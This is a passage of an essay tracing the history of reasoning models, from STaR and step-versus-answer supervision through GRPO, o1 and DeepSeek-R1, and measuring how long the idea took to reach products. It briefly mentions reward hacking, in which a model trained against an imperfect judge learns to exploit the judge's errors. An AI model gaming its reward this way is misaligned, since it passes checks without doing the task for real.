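Without hints, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because it learns nothing from the ones it fails. A hint gives the model the correct answer so that it can work backwards to the reasoning. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. Explaining why that is the answer is much easier than picking it from five options. The team calls this step rationalization. Reynolds and McDonell had warned against rationalizations in 2021, but the team generates them deliberately and trains the model to write them before the answer.

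The team used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz with five options per question, and on GSM8K.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
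| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J trained with STaR came within a point of the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model about 30 times its size that had been fine-tuned to answer directly. The GSM8K result was much less impressive. STaR nearly doubled GPT-J's score, but the model still failed about nine problems in ten. OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model had solved 20.6% after training on human solutions. This comparison is rough because the base models differ, but it suggests that a small model in 2022 learned more from human solutions than from its own. By the end of training, GPT-J had usable rationales for only 28.7% of the GSM8K training problems, and almost none of these came from the hints.

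The loop worked best on addition. GPT-J initially solved less than 1% of two-digit sums, even with scratchpad examples in its prompt. One round of training raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of sums with one to five digits. A version trained to answer directly reached 76.3%.

Zelikman and colleagues also report where the loop fails. Even on arithmetic, GPT-2, an older and weaker model, produced too few correct solutions to learn from. Yes-or-no questions are also a problem, because a model with bad reasoning is still right half the time. The team tried making the model's attempts more varied to find more solutions, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the scratchpads for addition became nonsense.

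### Why filtering is a form of reinforcement learning

STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but the team shows that it approximates a standard reinforcement learning method. Let x be a problem, y its known answer, and ẑ and ŷ the steps and answer that the model writes. The reward is 1 if ŷ = y and 0 otherwise. The total expected reward is

J = Σ_i E[ 1(ŷ_i = y_i) ]

To increase J, training changes the model's parameters in the direction of its gradient:

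∇J = Σ_i E[ 1(ŷ_i = y_i) · ∇ log P(ẑ_i, ŷ_i | x_i) ]

The second factor is the direction that makes a particular chain and answer more probable, and the first determines whether that direction is used. Suppose the model attempts three problems and solves only the first two. The third attempt contributes nothing, so training raises the probability of the two successful chains. Fine-tuning on those two chains would do the same, so discarding the failures amounts to applying a reward.

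The equivalence is only approximate. STaR normally uses the model's single most probable attempt at each problem, whereas reinforcement learning samples from many possible attempts. STaR also takes many training steps on one batch of solutions before collecting new ones. The chains written with hints depart further from the formula, because the model won't have those hints when it is tested.

These shortcuts reduce the resources the method needs but probably make it less accurate. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey, treats "STaR-like" methods as one of four families of reinforced fine-tuning and ranks them as needing the fewest resources. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that methods which filter and fine-tune tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as a baseline, reports that the method often harms calibration,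 the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

### How strong is the claim to be first?

Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as, to their knowledge, the first technique that let a pre-trained language model repeatedly use its own language ability to improve itself. The restriction to pre-trained language models matters because the network that queried a database in 2016 wasn't one, but had already learned from its own programs by reward. STaR's direct inspiration was expert iteration, a 2017 reinforcement learning method in which an apprentice learns from a slower expert, then replaces it.

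A closer rival appeared in February 2022, when Stanislas Polu, Ilya Sutskever and others applied expert iteration to a language model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. The project is relevant to o1's ancestry because Sutskever was at OpenAI, and Altman apparently later named him among those behind the company's reasoning work. STaR cites the project and points out how much it required, including problems translated into Lean and a separate value function. The proofs were also the system's intended output, not a way of reaching an answer. If reasoning in a formal language counts, the start could be a month earlier.

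| Test | STaR | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned computation | Partly | The model writes more steps for some problems than others, but mostly follows the pattern of its examples. |
| Written steps | Yes | The rationale is in ordinary language, or in scratchpad form for addition, and precedes the answer. |
| Trained behaviour | Yes | Fine-tuning instils the habit, though the best results still had worked examples in the prompt. |
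| Outcome reward | Yes | Only chains that end in the right answer enter the training data. |
| Descent | Moderate | Later researchers took over the loop, but OpenAI hasn't said whether o1 drew on it. |

No earlier candidate does as well on the first four tests. The paper also draws on those candidates, taking its prompts from Wei and colleagues, its addition format from the scratchpad paper and its maths problems from Cobbe and colleagues. It does not cite Ling's 2017 paper, and it credits Rajani and colleagues with some of the first work on rationales in language models.

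### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

Like other outcome rewards, STaR's filter accepts a chain with bad reasoning if its answer is right. A judge that checks each step could reject such a chain.

Researchers call checking the answer outcome supervision and checking the steps process supervision. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two kinds of judge. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution's final answer is right, as OpenAI's 2021 verifier did. A process reward model gives a separate estimate for each step:

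p_t = PRM(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}; s_t)

where q is the question, s₁ … s_{t−1} are the earlier steps, s_t is the step under examination and p_t is the probability that it is correct. To train an outcome model, one only has to compare answers. A process model needs a label for every step, which usually means paying people to read them.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (November 2022). They concluded that outcome feedback is an efficient way to get correct answers, but that correct reasoning requires process feedback or something that approximates it. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete check is available. Competition maths and programming fit that description fairly well, and they became the main subjects used to train reasoning models.

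In May 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* reported a result more favourable to step checking. Lightman and colleagues sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained judges on identical sets of solutions, varying only the kind of label. The judges trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. According to *TextualVerifier* (2025), the method reached 78.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Lightman's team says the comparison may be somewhat unfair to final-answer checking, because MATH contains unusually many cases where faulty reasoning reaches the right answer.

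The experiment compared judges, so it doesn't show that step labels are the best way to train the model that writes the solutions. A judge that only ranks finished solutions can still be useful if it makes some errors, but a model trained against it for thousands of steps may learn to exploit those errors. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *VeriGate* (2026) gives it as the reason not to rely on process reward models as the main reward.

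### Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

By early 2024, researchers were publishing methods for training the model that writes the solutions with reinforcement learning proper. One was *ReFT* (2024), from January. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two stages. The model is first fine-tuned on written solutions to learn the format. It then writes many solutions to the same problems and gets a positive reward for each right answer and a negative one for each wrong answer. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model one solution per problem, while ReFT lets it discover several. *ReFT* reports tests with two base models on three datasets, in which the method beat fine-tuning without using extra training questions.

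ReFT, which appeared about eight months before o1-preview, meets the definition of a trained reasoning model, at least for school maths. But it needs written solutions for the warm-up. *OpenRFT* (2024) tried to apply ReFT where no written solutions existed and found that it didn't work directly.

The other recipe came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in February 2024. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm ReFT used, that uses less compute. PPO trains a second model, a value model much like OpenAI's 2021 verifier, to predict the reward. The value model is usually about as large as the main model, and predicting the reward is hard because it comes only at the end.

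GRPO does without the value model. The main model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and the software compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Aᵢ is the advantage. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose right solutions get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

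GRPO trains the model away from failed attempts on any problem that it sometimes solves. STaR discarded failed attempts, but if the model then reached the right answer with a hint, it was trained on that new attempt.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1-preview

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview with two graphs of accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. One plots accuracy against the amount of reinforcement learning and the other against thinking time. Both use a logarithmic scale for compute, where each step multiplies the amount, so steady gains required more and more compute. The second graph mattered more to customers because it meant that the same model could do better if it ran for longer.

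The famous AIME result came from o1, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9.3%, o1-preview 44.6%, and o1 74.4%. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, o1-preview reached 56.7% and o1 83.3%.

OpenAI raised o1's score further, to 93%, by generating 1,000 solutions and ranking them with a learned scoring function. The 2021 verifiers used the same method but were much less reliable with large numbers of solutions, and Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall beyond 400. OpenAI also used a learned scorer, along with test cases, to choose which programs a specially trained version of o1 would submit to an informatics olympiad. The chosen programs scored 213 points, while a random choice would have averaged 156. This is evidence of continuity in method as well as personnel, but the scorer selected among o1's answers, and there is no evidence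 that it helped to train the model.

OpenAI said that reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach. It didn't disclose the algorithm or the training problems. *o1 a technical primer* argues that o1 has learned to search within its chain of thought and runs no separate search program, but concedes that outsiders don't know exactly how it works. OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the chain itself, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor a model's unaltered thoughts.

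### How long was the work unpublished?

The announcement doesn't say when the project began, so we can only infer how long it took. Sequoia Capital's podcast page, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, lists Hunter Lightman, who led the 2023 study of step checking, as a member of the o1 team. OpenAI published that closely related study in the spring of 2023, sixteen months before o1-preview, and at some point afterwards it stopped publishing what it learned.

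This makes it unlikely that work on o1 began with the public recipes of early 2024. It doesn't establish that o1 was already under way in May 2023, because Lightman may have joined the project later and the training method may have changed several times. The private period also makes it harder to measure a lag from publications, since the decisive experiment may have happened many months before anyone outside the company could know that the idea worked.

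DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning for maths when it published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. But DeepSeek probably learned from o1-preview how far the approach could go. It released its own reasoning model eleven months after GRPO.

### What DeepSeek-R1 showed to be enough

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The most informative experiment was on a preliminary model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied GRPO to its 671-billion-parameter base model, V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on written solutions. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between the required markers, but no person or machine graded the reasoning itself.

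R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote. During training, its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million in total. Unlike STaR, it benefited from varied attempts, perhaps because the base model was far stronger and because GRPO also learns from failed attempts.

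In the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the key ingredients for reasoning are hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. The model did not need human solutions, step labels or worked examples to score highly, though the training prompt still told it to think before it answered.

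R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next it collected good solutions from the improved model, a step similar to STaR's filter. It fine-tuned on these solutions together with other data and finished with more reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the readable examples initially lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, but the finished R1 reached 79.8%.

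DeepSeek's failed attempts are as useful as its successes for judging which earlier work mattered. It tried process reward models but gave them up because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and the model can easily exploit the reward model. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to explore possible moves in Go. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough value model to guide the search. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that DeepSeek places these failures early in the project without saying whether they came before R1-Zero.

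DeepSeek cautions that others might make both methods work, and step checking may return in another form. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whether solutions are correct, rewards only its final verdict, and finds that it also gets better at checking individual steps. Still, tracing o1 back to step labels doesn't show that reasoning models in general needed them.

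Another failure may help explain why this took until 2024. In early trials, DeepSeek's models with 7 and 16 billion parameters wrote longer solutions but repeated themselves, and they made no meaningful gains on AIME. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and for hard problems such models may not have existed in 2022. GPT-2 had failed at STaR's loop for a similar reason. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, so the reasoning stage cost far less than the base model it needed.

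### Did the base model already know how to reason?

R1-Zero's "pure" reinforcement learning started from V3-Base, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages that contained answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore says that R1-Zero did not learn to reason from nothing. In principle, some of its habits could have come from that earlier training data.

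To test this, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a maths model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any output from o1 was on the web. After reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that copying o1 isn't necessary. It also shows that a small model with enough mathematical training can benefit from reinforcement learning, so the earlier 7-billion-parameter trial didn't fail because of size alone.

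It is less clear how much the reward itself contributes. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, a blog essay, cites a study in which base models already corrected themselves before reinforcement learning, which mainly made them do so more often. It also cites a result on a later maths model from the Qwen family, in which random rewards improved the score on a maths test by 21%, compared with 29% for real rewards. If the same is true of Qwen2-Math-7B, DeepSeek's control is weaker than it looks, because almost any further training might have produced part of the gain.

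When *Nature*'s referees pressed DeepSeek about copying, the company said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggest the training method works without such examples. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, welcomed the openness but told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*) that it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models.

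### Which release should end the count?

An end event has to involve a product, which rules out ReFT and R1-Zero's training run, but several releases remain.

| Release | Date | What counts as deployment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | The public can use a chatbot that writes out steps, if it does so without a request. |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Customers can use a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. |
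| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Anyone can download such a model and read how to train one. |
| Models with optional reasoning | From February 2025 | Reasoning is a feature of a general-purpose model. |

ChatGPT is the hardest to assess because it came to show its working gradually, with no launch date. Ordinary chatbots were certainly doing something similar before o1. When DeepSeek gave 2024 competition problems to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the model solved 24.7% of them and its answers averaged 711 tokens, far more than a bare answer needs. R1 wrote out far more working, averaging 8,793 tokens, and solved 61.8%.

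R1 marks the spread of the method more than its first use. DeepSeek had already released a preview, R1-Lite, which the blog essay dates to 20 November 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, let users switch extended thinking on or off within one model. That release would be a sensible end event for someone who thinks an idea has been deployed only once it stops being a specialist product.

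For most purposes, o1-preview is the best choice for the first release. It was the first product to fit the definition of a trained reasoning model, and DeepSeek, a competitor of OpenAI, calls o1 the first reasoning model. o1-preview was an early version of o1, weaker than the one that made headlines, but people could use it the day it was announced. OpenAI has since retired it from its API.

The end event should also match the start event. STaR and o1-preview match well because both involve a model that learns from its own successful reasoning. If someone considers written steps the essential idea and starts from scratchpads or prompting, the lag should end at the first product that routinely wrote out steps, which was probably an ordinary chatbot. Measuring that lag to September 2024 adds the time it took to develop reinforcement learning for reasoning, which is a different idea.

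## How much does the start date change the measured lag?

The idea took 101 months to reach the public in o1-preview if it began with Graves's networks in March 2016, and 29 months if it began with STaR in March 2022. The four candidates from 2021 and 2022 appeared within about five months of one another, so choosing among them changes the lag little, while starting from 2016 or 2017 adds years.

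### The calculation

Each paper's lag runs from the day its authors first submitted it to arXiv, a website where AI researchers usually post their work before a conference publishes it, to 12 September 2024. The lags count only completed months, so a paper submitted on 29 March 2016 has a lag of 101 months, which ends on 29 August 2024, and the last 14 days are not counted.

GPT-3 users discovered step-by-step prompts in 2020, but the month is uncertain. The earliest possible date is the end of May, when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, so the true lag could be from 44 to 51 months.

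| Start event | Date | Months to o1-preview | Learned computation | Written steps | Trained behaviour | Outcome reward | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive computation time | 29 March 2016 | 101 | Yes | No | No | No | Weak |
| Written algebra solutions | 11 May 2017 | 88 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Users' step-by-step prompts | July 2020 | 50 | No | Yes | No | No | Weak |
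| GSM8K verifiers | 27 October 2021 | 34 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Strong |
| Scratchpads | 30 November 2021 | 33 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 28 January 2022 | 31 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Strong |
| STaR | 28 March 2022 | 29 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate |

Moving the start from the GSM8K verifiers to the algebra paper adds 54 months to the lag, and moving it to adaptive computation time adds 67. The mean of the seven lags, about 52 months, isn't a sensible compromise because it implies a start in May 2020, when none of the seven events took place.

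The lag also depends on how much of the finished method a work must contain to count as the start. If learned computation is enough, the lag is 101 months. If the system must write its steps in ordinary language, the lag is 88 months, or 50 if the 2017 model is excluded for relying too heavily on its calculator. If the model must also learn from its own successful reasoning, the lag is 29 months. If it must use reinforcement learning proper, as *ReFT* did, the lag is about eight months, and on Bergmann's definition it is zero. A short lag can therefore mean that companies moved quickly, or just that the definition already includes most of the product.

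Requiring the reasoning steps to be in ordinary language has a particularly large effect on the lag. The 2016 network that wrote database queries in Lisp already learned from its own steps, about 94 months before o1-preview. This requirement alone excludes that network and cuts the lag for learning from one's own steps to 29 months.

### Changing the end date instead

The end date is approximate because OpenAI released o1-preview in stages. According to *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (OpenAI, 2024), ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers got access on 12 September, with a limit of 30 messages a week, and Enterprise and education customers were to get it the following week. Free users had no access at launch, though OpenAI planned to give them the smaller o1-mini at an unspecified date. OpenAI also said that GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses in the near term, partly because o1-preview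 couldn't browse the web or accept files.

Using the date when enterprise customers got access would add only a week to the lag. Readers who think deployment requires free access might prefer the release of DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, while those who care only about a public chatbot that writes out its working might prefer the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The table repeats the calculation for both dates.

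| Start event | Months to ChatGPT | Months to o1-preview | Months to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive computation time | 80 | 101 | 105 |
| Written algebra solutions | 66 | 88 | 92 |
| Users' step-by-step prompts | 28 | 50 | 54 |
| GSM8K verifiers | 13 | 34 | 38 |
| Scratchpads | 12 | 33 | 37 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 10 | 31 | 35 |
| STaR | 8 | 29 | 33 |

Using R1 as the end date instead of o1-preview adds four months to every lag, while using ChatGPT subtracts 21 or 22. The lag therefore varies by about 26 months across the full range of end dates and by 72 months across the range of start dates, so the choice of start date has nearly three times the effect.

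For someone who has already settled on a start date in 2021 or 2022, the choice of deployment date affects the lag more. Choosing among the four papers from those years changes the lag by at most five months, while choosing between ChatGPT and o1-preview changes it by 21 months. Deciding what counts as deployment is therefore a better use of that person's time than deciding whether scratchpads or verifiers came first.

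Some combinations in the table don't measure anything useful. One is the 8 months from STaR to ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was not a trained reasoning model. The 10 months from chain-of-thought prompting to ChatGPT is easier to defend, if ChatGPT wrote out steps without being asked when it was released.

### Starting the clock when capable models exist

Graves and Ling's team could not have built o1, however much they wanted to, because the large pre-trained models that it depends on did not exist. There is a second way to count that allows for this. It starts the clock only when both the idea and its prerequisites are available, and splits the lag into two parts:

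waiting time = date of the last prerequisite − date of the idea

development time = date of release − date of the last prerequisite

If the prerequisites came before the idea, the waiting time is zero and the development time is the whole lag.

Two prerequisites are fairly obvious. The first is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* introduced on 12 June 2017. It uses attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on any part of the text, and has no recurrence, so it can do more of its work in parallel and train faster. The second is a large transformer pre-trained on ordinary text. The natural candidate is GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper on 28 May 2020.

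Counting from the transformer instead of the algebra paper shortens the lag by only a month. GPT-3 makes a much larger difference, because the 88 months from the algebra paper to o1-preview include about 37 months of waiting for GPT-3, followed by 51 months of development. For adaptive computation time, the wait for GPT-3 is about 50 months, followed by the same 51 months of development.

Measured this way, the longest lag is 51 months and the shortest is still 29, so the gap between them falls from 72 months to 22. Much of this narrowing is automatic and doesn't show closer agreement, because the formula gives 51 months to any idea older than GPT-3, including the procedure that Schmidhuber published in 1991.

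The split also assumes that the missing model was the only thing holding the idea back. If that were true, and GPT-3 had been available when the algebra paper appeared in May 2017, something like o1-preview would have followed 51 months later, in August 2021. Nobody can test this, and everything else that went into o1, such as faster chips and better reinforcement learning, would also have had to arrive that much earlier.

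There is decent evidence that researchers were waiting for better models. The plain-text networks of 2017 did no better than chance, chain-of-thought prompting made small models worse, and GPT-2 was too weak for STaR's loop. But a model smaller than GPT-3 may have been enough, since Cobbe and colleagues found that written solutions already helped a model about a thirtieth of the size of the largest GPT-3. In October 2019, Google released T5, whose largest version has 11 billion parameters. If T5 was good enough, some of the 37 months was a missed opportunity.

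GPT-3 may equally have been too weak to serve as the starting point. Cobbe's team estimated that the largest GPT-3 model would need at least 100 times as much training data to solve 80% of GSM8K by fine-tuning alone. By September 2024, according to OpenAI, the best recent models did so well on GSM8K that it no longer distinguished between them. Base models therefore improved greatly during the 51 months that this method counts as development. DeepSeek's early failures with smaller models also suggest that a stronger model was needed. If the real prerequisite was a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, most of the lag was spent waiting for a good enough base model.

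The next table shows how the 88 months divide under each assumption, rounded to the nearest month.

| Last prerequisite | Waiting | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (June 2017) | 1 | 87 |
| T5 (October 2019) | 29 | 59 |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 37 | 51 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 70 | 18 |

With GPT-4 as the prerequisite, all seven start events give a development time of 18 months, so choosing 2016 or 2022 makes no difference. But the result then depends on which model is considered good enough. That choice can put the development time anywhere from 18 to 87 months, a range of 69 months, compared with 72 for the choice of start event.

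I would still rather measure the lag from the prerequisite than ignore the problem, because a lag of 88 months wrongly suggests that developers spent seven years on the method. But I would name the prerequisite next to the number.

### Errors that distort the figure

The largest error comes from defining the idea broadly at the start date and narrowly at the end date. Graves's 2016 idea was much broader than the method behind o1, and the lag between them is 101 months. With the narrow definition at both ends, from STaR to o1-preview, the lag is 29 months. The other 72 months include the time it took to develop pre-trained language models and written reasoning, neither of which was part of Graves's idea. A smaller error of the same kind occurs when the idea is defined as written steps alone, but the lag is measured from chain-of-thought prompting to o1-preview instead of ChatGPT, which adds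 21 months.

Conference dates make lags too short, because papers usually appear online first. For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, the algebra paper, the error is small. Using its proceedings date of July 2017 reduces the lag from 88 months to about 86. The error is much larger for the 2022 papers. Wei and colleagues and Zelikman and colleagues both published in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2022, which opened on 28 November. Counting from that day gives both papers a lag of 21 months, instead of 31 and 29, and removes the two-month gap between them. It also puts chain-of-thought prompting only two days before the release of ChatGPT.

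Mixing the two kinds of date can reverse the order of events. *Show Your Work* appeared at a workshop of ICLR, another AI conference, in April 2022. Someone who uses that date for scratchpads but submission dates for chain-of-thought prompting and STaR will conclude that scratchpads came last. Citation years can also hide the order. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites both the scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers as works of 2022, though its text correctly places scratchpads first.

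Revisions cause a similar problem, since arXiv shows the newest version of a paper by default. Wei and colleagues last revised their paper on 10 January 2023, and counting from that date would cut the lag from 31 months to 20. Graves last revised his on 21 February 2017, which would cut the lag from 101 months to 90. The first submission is the right date for the idea, but it may be too early for a particular result, such as PaLM's score on GSM8K.

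Unpublished work is harder to correct for. People who look only for papers will miss the users of 2020. The lag is 50 months counting from those users, about 43 from the first paper to describe their trick, and 31 from the first paper to measure it across many kinds of task. Work inside companies may leave no public record. If a laboratory had privately trained a model on its own successful reasoning six months before STaR, the lag for that idea would be 35 months instead of 29.

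Secrecy also affects the end date. When OpenAI launched o1-preview on 12 September, it said it had begun giving the American and British AI Safety Institutes early access to a research version of the model. A working version therefore existed before the launch, so the lag to a working model was shorter than the lag to a product, though OpenAI didn't say by how much.

The last error is choosing the start after seeing which line of research succeeded. In 2016 nobody could have known that written steps would reach the market before hidden computation. If companies had adopted looped models, historians would probably treat adaptive computation time as the obvious start and chain-of-thought prompting as a side branch. If no product yet relies on learned hidden computation, the lag for the 2016 idea had reached 126 months by October 2026, already 25 months longer than the lag in the table.

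The five tests also have this weakness, because they describe what o1 turned out to be. This is partly why STaR, which gives the shortest lag, does best on the first four. Using histories written before September 2024 reduces the bias, because the success of o1 could not have influenced them. The 2022 survey credits Wei and colleagues, which gives a lag of 31 months. Zhou's 2023 list of predecessors begins with Ling, which gives 88 months. The two lags still differ by 57 months.

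## What does this lag tell a forecaster about newer ideas?

Forecasters care about the lag because it figures in a common argument that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, is far off. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Present methods won't lead to transformative AI without at least one important new idea.
2. Nobody has had that idea yet.
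3. A new idea in AI takes many years to get from its first appearance to a working product.
4. So transformative AI is many years away.

The history of reasoning models bears only on the third step. A lag of 101 months supports it and a lag of 31 months makes it look weak. But a short lag wouldn't show that transformative AI is close, because nobody knows how long it will take to find the idea:

time to deployment = time until someone has the idea + lag from idea to deployment

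If AI needs several new ideas, the total delay also depends on whether researchers can develop them in parallel. Suppose it needs three, and each has to be in use before work on the next can start. The lags alone would add up to 93 months at 31 months each, or about 25 years at 101 months each. If researchers could develop all three at the same time, the total would be no longer than the slowest idea's lag.

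### Brooks's ten to twenty years

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. His main example is the neural network. Researchers published the first computational models of neurons in 1943, and around 1960 they settled on a type still recognisable in today's networks. Deep networks overtook other methods of labelling images in 2012, and large language models came about a decade later, after what Brooks counts as sixty years of research.

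After its first release, a technology also has to spread before it can change the economy. Brooks thinks that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, even though copies cost nothing to make, and that the technologies that reshaped the world's economy took over 50 years of large-scale use to do it. If he is right, a few years' difference in the lag between laboratory demonstration and first release hardly matters for forecasting economic transformation.

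Reasoning models arrived faster than his first figure of ten to twenty years, though. That figure measures the time to a demonstration, which normally comes before a product. Even so, the longest of the seven lags to o1-preview, which starts in 2016, is under eight and a half years.

Brooks's account suggests a reply, though he doesn't discuss reasoning models. He writes that once a technology works well in the laboratory, a gold rush often follows, with major tweaks to essentially the same idea every six months or so. Perhaps o1 was a tweak to the large language model rather than a new idea. That description is reasonable, but it makes the rule hard to test, because if we call every fast development a tweak, new ideas are slow by definition.

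### From a prompt to a product in under three years

The opposite reading dates reasoning from chain-of-thought prompting, which was 31 months old when OpenAI released o1-preview. On this view, a missing idea would hold AI back for only two or three years after someone thought of it. A researcher can try a new idea on an existing model without building a factory or a supply chain, and the companies that do much of the research already have products that could use it.

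A reader of Brooks's essay similarly asked whether generative AI might shorten adoption from the usual 20 to 50 years to perhaps 10. Brooks replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different", which people had also made about every technology in his examples. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of the reader's suggestion, but it doesn't refute it. One can measure whether lags have become shorter, provided one uses the same rule for old and new technologies.

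A forecaster who relies on the fast reading takes for granted the large models that made the prompts work. If the next idea also needs something that doesn't exist yet, 31 months will be too short.

### The same dispute in the 1960s

People were arguing about where to start the count long before language models existed. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending paid off. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris missile and the C-141 transport aircraft. For each system, a team of specialists listed the technology that its predecessor lacked, then traced that technology back to events, each consisting of a novel idea and the work that first tested it. The teams documented 710 events, of which about 91% were technology and 9% were science. Undirected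 science, done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem, accounted for only 0.3%.

Results from research on a specific problem reached the design of a weapon after a median of nine years, while results from undirected research could take 20 years or more.

The IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), a study for the National Science Foundation, reached the opposite conclusion about undirected research. It traced five innovations: the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way to trap molecules in frozen gas). About 70% of the events it found were research done with no application in mind, and all five innovations originated in such research.

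One reason for the disagreement is how far back each team looked. Project Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. Its history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with their first commercial use in the early 1950s. Across the five innovations, about 70% of the undirected research took place more than 20 years before the innovation appeared, so a 20-year limit would have excluded most of it. The defense office's report warns against drawing conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research, because many of the important events fell outside the period it covered.

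The time limit probably isn't the whole explanation. On Hindsight's own timelines, events become rarer further back than about five years before a system's development, which is well within the limit. The two studies also looked at different kinds of technology and sorted research by different rules, and each study's result favoured the kind of research its sponsor paid for.

Hindsight's comparison with older systems is the part most relevant to reasoning models. If we compare o1 with GPT-4o as its predecessor, written steps don't count as new, because GPT-4o already wrote them out on maths problems. That leaves large-scale reinforcement learning on those steps, which would date the start to STaR in March 2022 or to something later. If we instead follow every ingredient back to its origin, as TRACES did, we arrive at Graves in 2016 and then at much older work.

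Both methods are legitimate, but Hindsight's measures how long it took to add what was missing, while the one in TRACES measures how long it took to assemble everything. Hindsight's method is the better fit for someone who believes that today's AI lacks one ingredient, and it will usually give a shorter lag.

### Seventeen years in medicine

Medical research is often said to take 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers and found that three estimates of 17 years measured different things.

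One estimate measured the time from original research to use in practice by adding up figures from other people's studies of separate stages. Another traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of published papers. The third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, but the review's table gives 12 years as the average and 17 as the top of the range. The first estimate is also uncertain, because the source gives a range of 6 to 13 years for one stage, and accounting for the whole range could raise the total from 17 years to 23.

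Drugs show most clearly how much the start matters, because the end of the count is nearly the same in each of these studies:

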